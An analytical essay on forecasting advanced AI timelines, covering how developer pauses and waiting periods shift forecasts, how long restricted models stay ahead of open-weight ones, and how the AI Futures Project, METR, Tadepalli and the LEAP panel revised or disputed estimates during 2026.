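Most of these pauses may have barely changed when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate the effect of Anthropic's November measures. Lifland estimates that if a company delays one pretraining run (the initial and most expensive stage of training) by six weeks, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later in the median case. Research continues during the delay, so most of the time isn't lost. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

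WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Both views can hold because a six-week delay can lose a company its lead over a rival without much changing the date when some company reaches the milestone.

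Anthropic also announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait can have more effect than a six-week delay because the company must wait again after every new model. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which in Lifland's model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous.

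A delay changes a forecast more when the forecast's probability is concentrated in a short period. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the cumulative chance of arrival grows by four percentage points a month, and a two-month delay lowers his forecast for November from 50% to about 42%. Lifland's forecast took 31 months to rise from 10% to 50%, so the same delay would lower his 50% by less than three points.

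A forecaster should therefore treat short delays and long slowdowns as separate cases. In the invented example, suppose she gives a 30% chance to full speed, a 50% chance to delays of a couple of months and a 20% chance to a slowdown lasting years. If the milestone's probability is 60%, 56% and 20% in the three cases, the overall forecast is 50%. If she treated the short delays like the long slowdown, she would get 32%.

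### What companies promise and what they do

Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that public commitments don't predict developers' conduct well, which makes the chance of a long slowdown harder to estimate. For years, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed the pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

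In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The following month, METR finished its study, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This isn't strong evidence that Amodei didn't mean what he wrote, because progress in October depended largely on decisions made months earlier. The six-week delay came at the end of November, and Amodei said it had nothing to do with any incident.

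The delay doesn't mean a longer pause is likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders can't tell what evidence would change his mind. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, it will extend the delay.

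thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its hand in ways that aren't obvious. A single costly decision is therefore hard to interpret. The cost may also be smaller than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although one day's rise could have had many causes.

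OpenAI has stated conflicting aims. It wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target like this is a poor forecast of when the company will succeed, since ambitious dates also help attract staff and investors. It is better evidence of what the company will try to do, and makes a voluntary pause of several years before 2028 less likely. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in September. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree not to exceed a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better.

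Exame suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though his essay announces no agreement or rule. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He thinks new capabilities might appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. Companies use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing this number. Even if every developer agreed to a limit, a forecaster would not know its level or when anyone would reach it.

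Actions that require sacrifice probably deserve more weight than statements, and specific promises more than vague ones. OpenAI said in a post that its August security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and it did stop some training. Its September promise to resume once it was confident in its safeguards was much less informative, because only OpenAI could judge when it was confident. The January start date of Anthropic's training run is specific, but outsiders can't see a training run begin.

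### How long one company can keep a capability from misusers

Misuse depends on a different decision, which is whether a developer keeps a model to itself, offers it to vetted customers, releases it with safeguards, or publishes its weights. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models. Such restraint limits misuse only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

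Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. On the cyber tasks used by the UK's AI Security Institute, the lag is four to seven months. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If closed models have improved quickly, an open model that matches those of four months ago can still be far behind today's.

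Suppose a company restricts a dangerous model to vetted customers for a year. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, attackers can download it and remove its safeguards, so the restriction delays wide access by four months instead of twelve. In the earlier made-up example of criminal groups, full access to AI added $17.7 million of harm a year. A restriction that nobody gets around would prevent $5.9 million of that harm if open models caught up after four months, and $10.3 million if they took seven.

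This inference assumes that open-weight developers would progress just as fast if the leading company released nothing. If they learn from closed models' answers and published methods, withholding a model slows them down too, and restraint is worth more than the lag suggests. Restraint is worth less if a rival company releases a comparable closed model with weaker safeguards before any open one appears.

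The lag between open and closed models also describes average ability across many tests, or ability on one set of cyber tasks. Open models could be much further behind in the laboratory skills that matter for a biological attack, or hardly behind at all. The lag is measured from the closed model's release. If the company had finished the model two and a half months before releasing it, open models would be about six and a half months behind what the company had internally.

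Forecasts of when the public could download a given capability also depend on open-weight developers' decisions. If all of them stopped publishing their weights, the past lag would no longer predict that date. But the public could still download the capability if even one of them published a model that had it. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. They would probably influence each other, so the real figure could be quite different.

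Forecasts of misuse should therefore state what they assume about access. For example, a forecaster could give one probability of at least one major attack by the end of 2027 if no open-weight model reaches this level, and another if one does by June. These two probabilities are more useful than a single probability that averages them.

### Why a pause can look dangerous

A conditional forecast estimates what is likely if an event happens, not how much the event would change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of people asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes even if a Democratic victory did no harm, because a bad economy might lead voters to choose the Democrats and then continue after the election.

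Pauses have the same problem, because companies may pause when something has gone wrong. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. Take an invented case in which one world in five is alarming and the rest are calm, and a pause halves the risk of a disaster in either:

| | Share of worlds | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
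| Calm | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

Most pauses happen in alarming worlds, so the average risk is 3.5% in worlds with a pause and about 1.5% in worlds without one. A correct conditional forecast would therefore link pausing to more than twice the risk. But if developers paused in every world, the average risk would be 1.4%, and if they never paused, it would be 2.8%. A politician who read the conditional forecast as advice would oppose pausing, even though it halves the risk.

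Prediction markets can't settle the causal question because they can pay out only on what people observe, and nobody observes what would have happened if the company had decided differently. Astral Codex Ten describes a workaround that combines many conditional forecasts. In the table, comparing alarming worlds with each other and calm worlds with each other gives the right answer. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people about but manageable for an AI forecaster. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. For AI companies, the variable that matters most may also be a private test result that no outsider knows to include.

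The distinction also affects the 46% calculated earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates what would happen if developers went at full speed, including in worlds where they would actually slow down. The formula requires the probability only in worlds where they do go at full speed, which may be the ones where progress is unimpressive and nobody sees a reason to stop.

For example, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a slowdown by developers, the chance of reaching the milestone is 90% if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, which averages 60%, as before. A slowdown cuts each chance to a third, so the average falls to 20%, also as before. If developers have a 60% chance of slowing down when progress is fast and a 10% chance when it is slow, the overall chance of a slowdown is 35%. The probability of reaching the milestone is then 41%, five points lower than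 when the decision did not depend on the speed of progress.

### Forecasts that change the decision

A company's leaders can read forecasts too, and Lifland and colleagues clearly hope they will. In their November post, they argue that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. They thus use a forecast that assumes no slowdown as their main argument for one.

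Some evidence suggests that signs of fast progress can influence a company. In September, Amodei said the speed of AI's recent progress was one of two things that had convinced him of the need to slow down. He was describing what he had seen himself, though, and it's unclear whether outsiders' forecasts influenced him.

Publishing a forecast could also speed up development. A rival that reads that a decisive technology is a year away may hurry, and investors may push it to. In the invented example, if publishing the forecast raised the chance of a slowdown from 35% to 50%, the probability of the milestone would fall from 46% to 40%. If publishing it instead started a race and cut the chance of a slowdown to 20%, the probability would rise to 52%.

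The conditional forecasts of 60% and 20% could stay the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish them separately from the chance of a slowdown. Forecasters can then revise that chance as companies react. However, a forecaster whose warning works may never find out whether the 60% was right.

### Ranges without probabilities

Some forecasters describe several possible futures without assigning them probabilities. Bengio and colleagues do this in the *International AI Safety Report* with the three paths to 2030 mentioned earlier. They suggest that progress could slow or plateau if data or energy runs short, or accelerate if AI begins to speed up AI research.

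Calling the three scenarios "plausible", without giving probabilities, has advantages for the document. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and they would have found it much harder to agree on a 15% chance of a plateau than on the word "plausible". Readers also can't mistake three scenarios for a single predicted date, and governments can check whether their plans would work in each.

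The three scenarios cover nearly everything that could happen, so almost no outcome would prove them wrong. "Plausible" could mean 5% to one reader and 40% to another. The examples of what might slow progress also leave out a deliberate decision by developers to slow down, which became a much more obvious possibility in the months after the report appeared in February. Bengio and colleagues have tried to be more specific elsewhere, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for scenarios and forecasts.

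A policymaker often needs only a rough probability. Suppose some preparations cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a milestone arrives by 2030. They are worth paying for if the milestone has more than a 10% chance of arriving by then. The invented forecast of 36% to 56% is enough to justify them, even though the forecaster doesn't know whether the chance of a slowdown is nearer 10% or 60%. Calling the milestone "plausible" isn't enough, because people might use that word for a chance below 10%.

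## How forecasters revise their estimates

A forecaster who publishes a probability usually has to revise it before the question resolves. Readers can use these revisions to judge her forecasting before the outcome is known.

### What a coherent forecaster can expect

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and a company is about to publish an important test result. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the result will raise her estimate to 70%, and a three-in-four chance that it will lower it to 30%. Her average estimate after the result is

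$$0.25\times70\%+0.75\times30\%=40\%$$

which matches what she says now. If the average came to 50%, she would already have reason to say 50%. A coherent forecaster therefore can't expect her probability to move in a known direction on average. She can expect a fall to be more likely than a rise, as here, provided the rise would be larger.

Forecasters who under-react to news tend to revise again in the same direction, while those who over-react tend to reverse their earlier revisions. But a small revision isn't always an under-reaction. The biosecurity forecasters who barely changed their estimates after the laboratory trial may have thought that novices accounted for little of the risk.

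Coherence also limits how often large jumps should happen. A coherent forecaster who starts at probability $p$ has at most a $p/q$ chance of ever reaching a higher probability $q$. If she says 10% on many unrelated questions, she should later reach 50% on no more than a fifth of them.

These rules apply to probabilities but not to median dates, which is how most people quote AI forecasts. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, its median date is about 6.6 years away. After a year without it, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved a year later, as the forecaster knew it would if the milestone didn't arrive. This predictable delay isn't a mistake, because early arrivals would balance it, but the forecasts stop once the milestone arrives.

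### A year of changes at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which publishes updates roughly every quarter, provides the most detailed public record of revisions. Its recent medians concern two milestones, the Automated Coder and the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
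| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December update came mostly from a change of method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. This assumption matters a lot because research that would take four years at today's pace would take two years at an average of twice that pace, but 3.2 years at 1.25 times that pace.

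Kokotajlo's own forecast moved by roughly two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out, and other members of the team had later dates. In December he said "around 2030". Newspapers instead treated the update as a delay to the AI 2027 scenario, whose dates were earlier than the team's medians when it was published. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

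He also cited new evidence, saying that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Others had drawn a similar conclusion. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast.

In April the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists new data from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a change in method to METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his judgement of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

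By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's faster doubling time mattered more than his lower horizon requirement. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a three-year horizon is 12.3 doublings from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and a one-year horizon is 10.7. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching three years takes 68 months. The faster doubling time cuts that by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts another six. The group's model lets horizons grow faster than exponentially, so the real effects were probably smaller.

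Much of the change in doubling time seems to have come from METR's new test suite. When METR switched suites, its own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 5.4 months to 4.3. A reader who attributed the whole April revision to better models would have overestimated how much the models had surprised the group.

The August dates were slightly earlier, although the group had added two new ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, three forecasters then used their own judgement to adjust the model's results. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because the AI 2027 scenario, slowed to 75% of its pace, would reach the milestone in mid-2027. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated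 Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

The forecasters clarified in August that their forecasts assume development at full speed. Some of them had already been assuming this, although the project's supplementary materials implied otherwise. A forecast date can therefore differ between April and August even if nobody changed their mind about the technology. The forecasters also acknowledge that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before setting some of his inputs.

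### The November revision

The fourth revision was much larger and came within a week of METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. These estimates give the AI-driven speed-up of $2^{0.8}\approx1.7$ that Lifland and colleagues use.

The estimate of 1.7 looks more precise than METR's evidence allows. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which would change the estimate to 1.2 or 2.4 if AI's share stayed at 80%. If the total is 2 but AI's share is only half, the estimate is 1.4.

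Even the fastest of the August models, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. To obtain new dates, the authors filtered the model. It runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. From 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7. The authors also tried several simpler methods:

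| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI handles | late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

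The two dates in the second row depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The two dates in the third row depend on whether they trust the staff's reports or assume that AI did almost nothing to speed up research a year earlier. Keeping only the model runs that also have a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates than February 2027, because many of the runs that reach 1.7 in November were accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between those months.

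All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement thezvi quotes. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a range that appears to span the authors' separate answers.

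The forecasters wrote quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are "very unlikely" to undermine the main conclusions. They also tried to find out why the August model had been so wrong, but reached no firm answer.

That is a weakness in the filtered date. Suppose someone fully trusts the August model's 4%, and thinks METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should give the speed-up a probability of only

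$$\frac{0.04\times0.7}{0.04\times0.7+0.96\times0.1}\approx23\%$$

The forecasters take METR's figure much more seriously than that, so they must have either great confidence in METR or much less confidence in their model. If they doubt the model, its February 2027 date deserves less weight than the simpler methods. But most of those methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

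### Was the jump too large?

In August Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, he gave it about an 18% chance by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to be able to code, so his probability of one by the end of 2027 should have been no higher than that in August, and by November it was above 50%.

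A coherent forecaster who gives an event an 18% chance has up to a 36% chance of later raising that estimate to at least 50%, so this jump doesn't show that either forecast was unreasonable. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, which is slightly more suspicious because under-reacting to evidence would produce that pattern. But if moves in either direction were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

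thezvi thinks many people had under-reacted. He points out that Anthropic's September system card already gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and argues that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report had previously made a mistake. He himself made only minor changes. Some of the AI Futures Project's apparent jump may come from its schedule, since it had published nothing comparable since mid-August. A group that revised its forecast privately in September and again in November would show readers one large change.

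The November revision also reversed the December one on how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. The forecasters had lowered their assumption in December, but eleven months later they had evidence of a large speed-up. Their grading of AI 2027 shifted too. In August they judged that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that AI's speed-up of research was much further behind than most of the other measures. By November they judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. They may have overreacted in December, or they may have responded sensibly to what they knew and then been surprised.

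### The case against the new dates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted METR's result after checking public data, but later came to doubt it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, a model by the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt would predict a speed-up by a factor of 1.24. Since the total speed-up was a factor of 2, that would leave a factor of about 1.6 for everything else, including AI. Tadepalli has no figures showing that Anthropic expanded its computing power for experiments this quickly, but he finds it hard to believe that a company would make its researchers far more productive without giving them more computing power.

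He also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. His earlier calculation used a sevenfold speed-up for each researcher. Under the same assumptions, that is worth about $7^2=49$ times as many researchers, because adding people who work separately helps less than making each person faster. But Anthropic would then sooner dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI.

OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times per researcher, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This is good evidence that people exaggerate when they report speed-ups as multiples. But the survey doesn't directly measure AI's whole contribution,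 because it compares frontier AI with an older model rather than with no AI. Anthropic may also use its models differently, so the result may not apply there.

He next points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models have closed much of the public gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, although its published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If a company's own AI had become the main source of its progress, DeepMind should have found it harder to catch up. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models.

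Even if METR is right about research, its forecast for white-collar work also depends on how well AI does outside research. AI might struggle there, for example because data on other work are hard to collect, and METR's report seems to offer no evidence about whether it will. This makes the group's 35–65% estimate for white-collar work more doubtful than its date for an AI researcher.

Naam objects that AI does much worse on real work than forecasts imply. His objection rests on little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures comparable to OpenAI's and Google's, so he and METR could both be right about different companies. thezvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%.

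Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters react strongly to signs of fast progress but ignore signs of slow progress, their estimates will drift in a predictable direction and so fail the test of coherence.

### Smaller changes in larger groups

The LEAP panel lets readers compare the same people's answers over time. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how AI's impact on society by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 compares with the rise of humans. Panelists gave each level a probability, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level.

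Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Their most common top choice went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

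The expected level changed by one point or less for 74% of participants, rose by more than a point for 15% and fell by more than a point for 11%. If those percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people made large increases and 29 made large decreases. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, although the averages also reflect the many smaller changes.

Some of these changes may reflect inconsistent answers rather than revised views. Few people remember exactly how they divided 100% among ten levels nine months earlier, so someone whose views hadn't changed could easily give a different answer. The institute could measure this effect by asking some panelists the same question twice within a week or two. Without this check, it's unclear whether the 11% responded to disappointing news or just answered inconsistently.

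On Metaculus, the crowd's date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later over a similar period. The two forecasts answer different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Metaculus question is when one system will pass a fixed set of tests, including a Turing test (passing as human in conversation) and learning an old video game. LEAP's question is about society in 2040, and an AI could transform the economy without meeting Metaculus's criteria, for example because its developer never bothered to make it play the game.

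Definitions probably explain part of the difference, and the passage of time could explain more. The median date for something that hasn't happened tends to move later even if nobody becomes more pessimistic, whereas LEAP's question always refers to 2040. Separating the two effects would require comparing Metaculus's forecasts for a fixed date, such as the probability of a weakly general AI by the end of 2030. If that probability had risen while the median date moved later, Metaculus's forecasters would have become more confident that it would arrive by then, but less confident that it would arrive very soon.

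### Does frequent revision make a forecast worthless?

After the December update, a reader commented on the AI Futures Project's post that moving the forecast from 2027 to 2031 "makes me lose some trust in your forecasting capabilities". Counted from 2023, the wait had doubled to eight years. The reader asked whether anyone could now test the model before 2031, and wanted each author to predict smaller milestones.

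Kokotajlo told one reader that the authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. Another reader, a physician, approved of the revision and compared the model to the ones doctors use for prognosis, which also improve as researchers revise their structure. The authors also said that their uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence arrives, but could easily grow if progress turned out slow, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.

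A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading post wondered whether large swings in the forecast were predictable. The timing sometimes is, since everyone may know that an important report is due, but the direction isn't, at least if the forecasters are coherent.

Both the complaint and the defence can be right, depending on whether the revisions carry information. Take the forecaster who started at 40%. If she never revises and 40% is correct on average, her expected Brier score is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. Suppose she revises to 70% a quarter of the time and to 30% the rest of the time. Her expected score then depends on why she moves:

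| What she does | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Revises in response to real information | 0.21 |
| Stays at 40% | 0.24 |
| Revises at random | 0.27 |

Informed revisions improve a forecaster's score by exactly as much as random ones worsen it, compared with leaving the forecast unchanged. The number of revisions doesn't show whether they are informed or random.

To find out whether forecasters' revisions are informed or random, someone would have to keep every old forecast and score it alongside the newer ones on the same questions. If the later forecasts score better, the revisions were informed. With revisions of the size in this example, about 60 independent questions would give an 80% chance of telling informed revisions from random ones. The forecasts would have to be probabilities for fixed dates, with the same definitions and assumption about slowdowns each time.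 Forecasters who use a model could also run the old version on new data, to show how much of a revision came from changing the model.

The AI Futures Project meets some of these conditions. It publishes its inputs, dates its forecasts and explains most changes, but it added the assumption of full speed in August and changed its main milestone in November. Its model also makes short-range predictions that outsiders can score, such as the one about AI's speed-up by November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, Kokotajlo's August model gave the outcome a probability below 4%, for a log score of at least 3.2 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.69.
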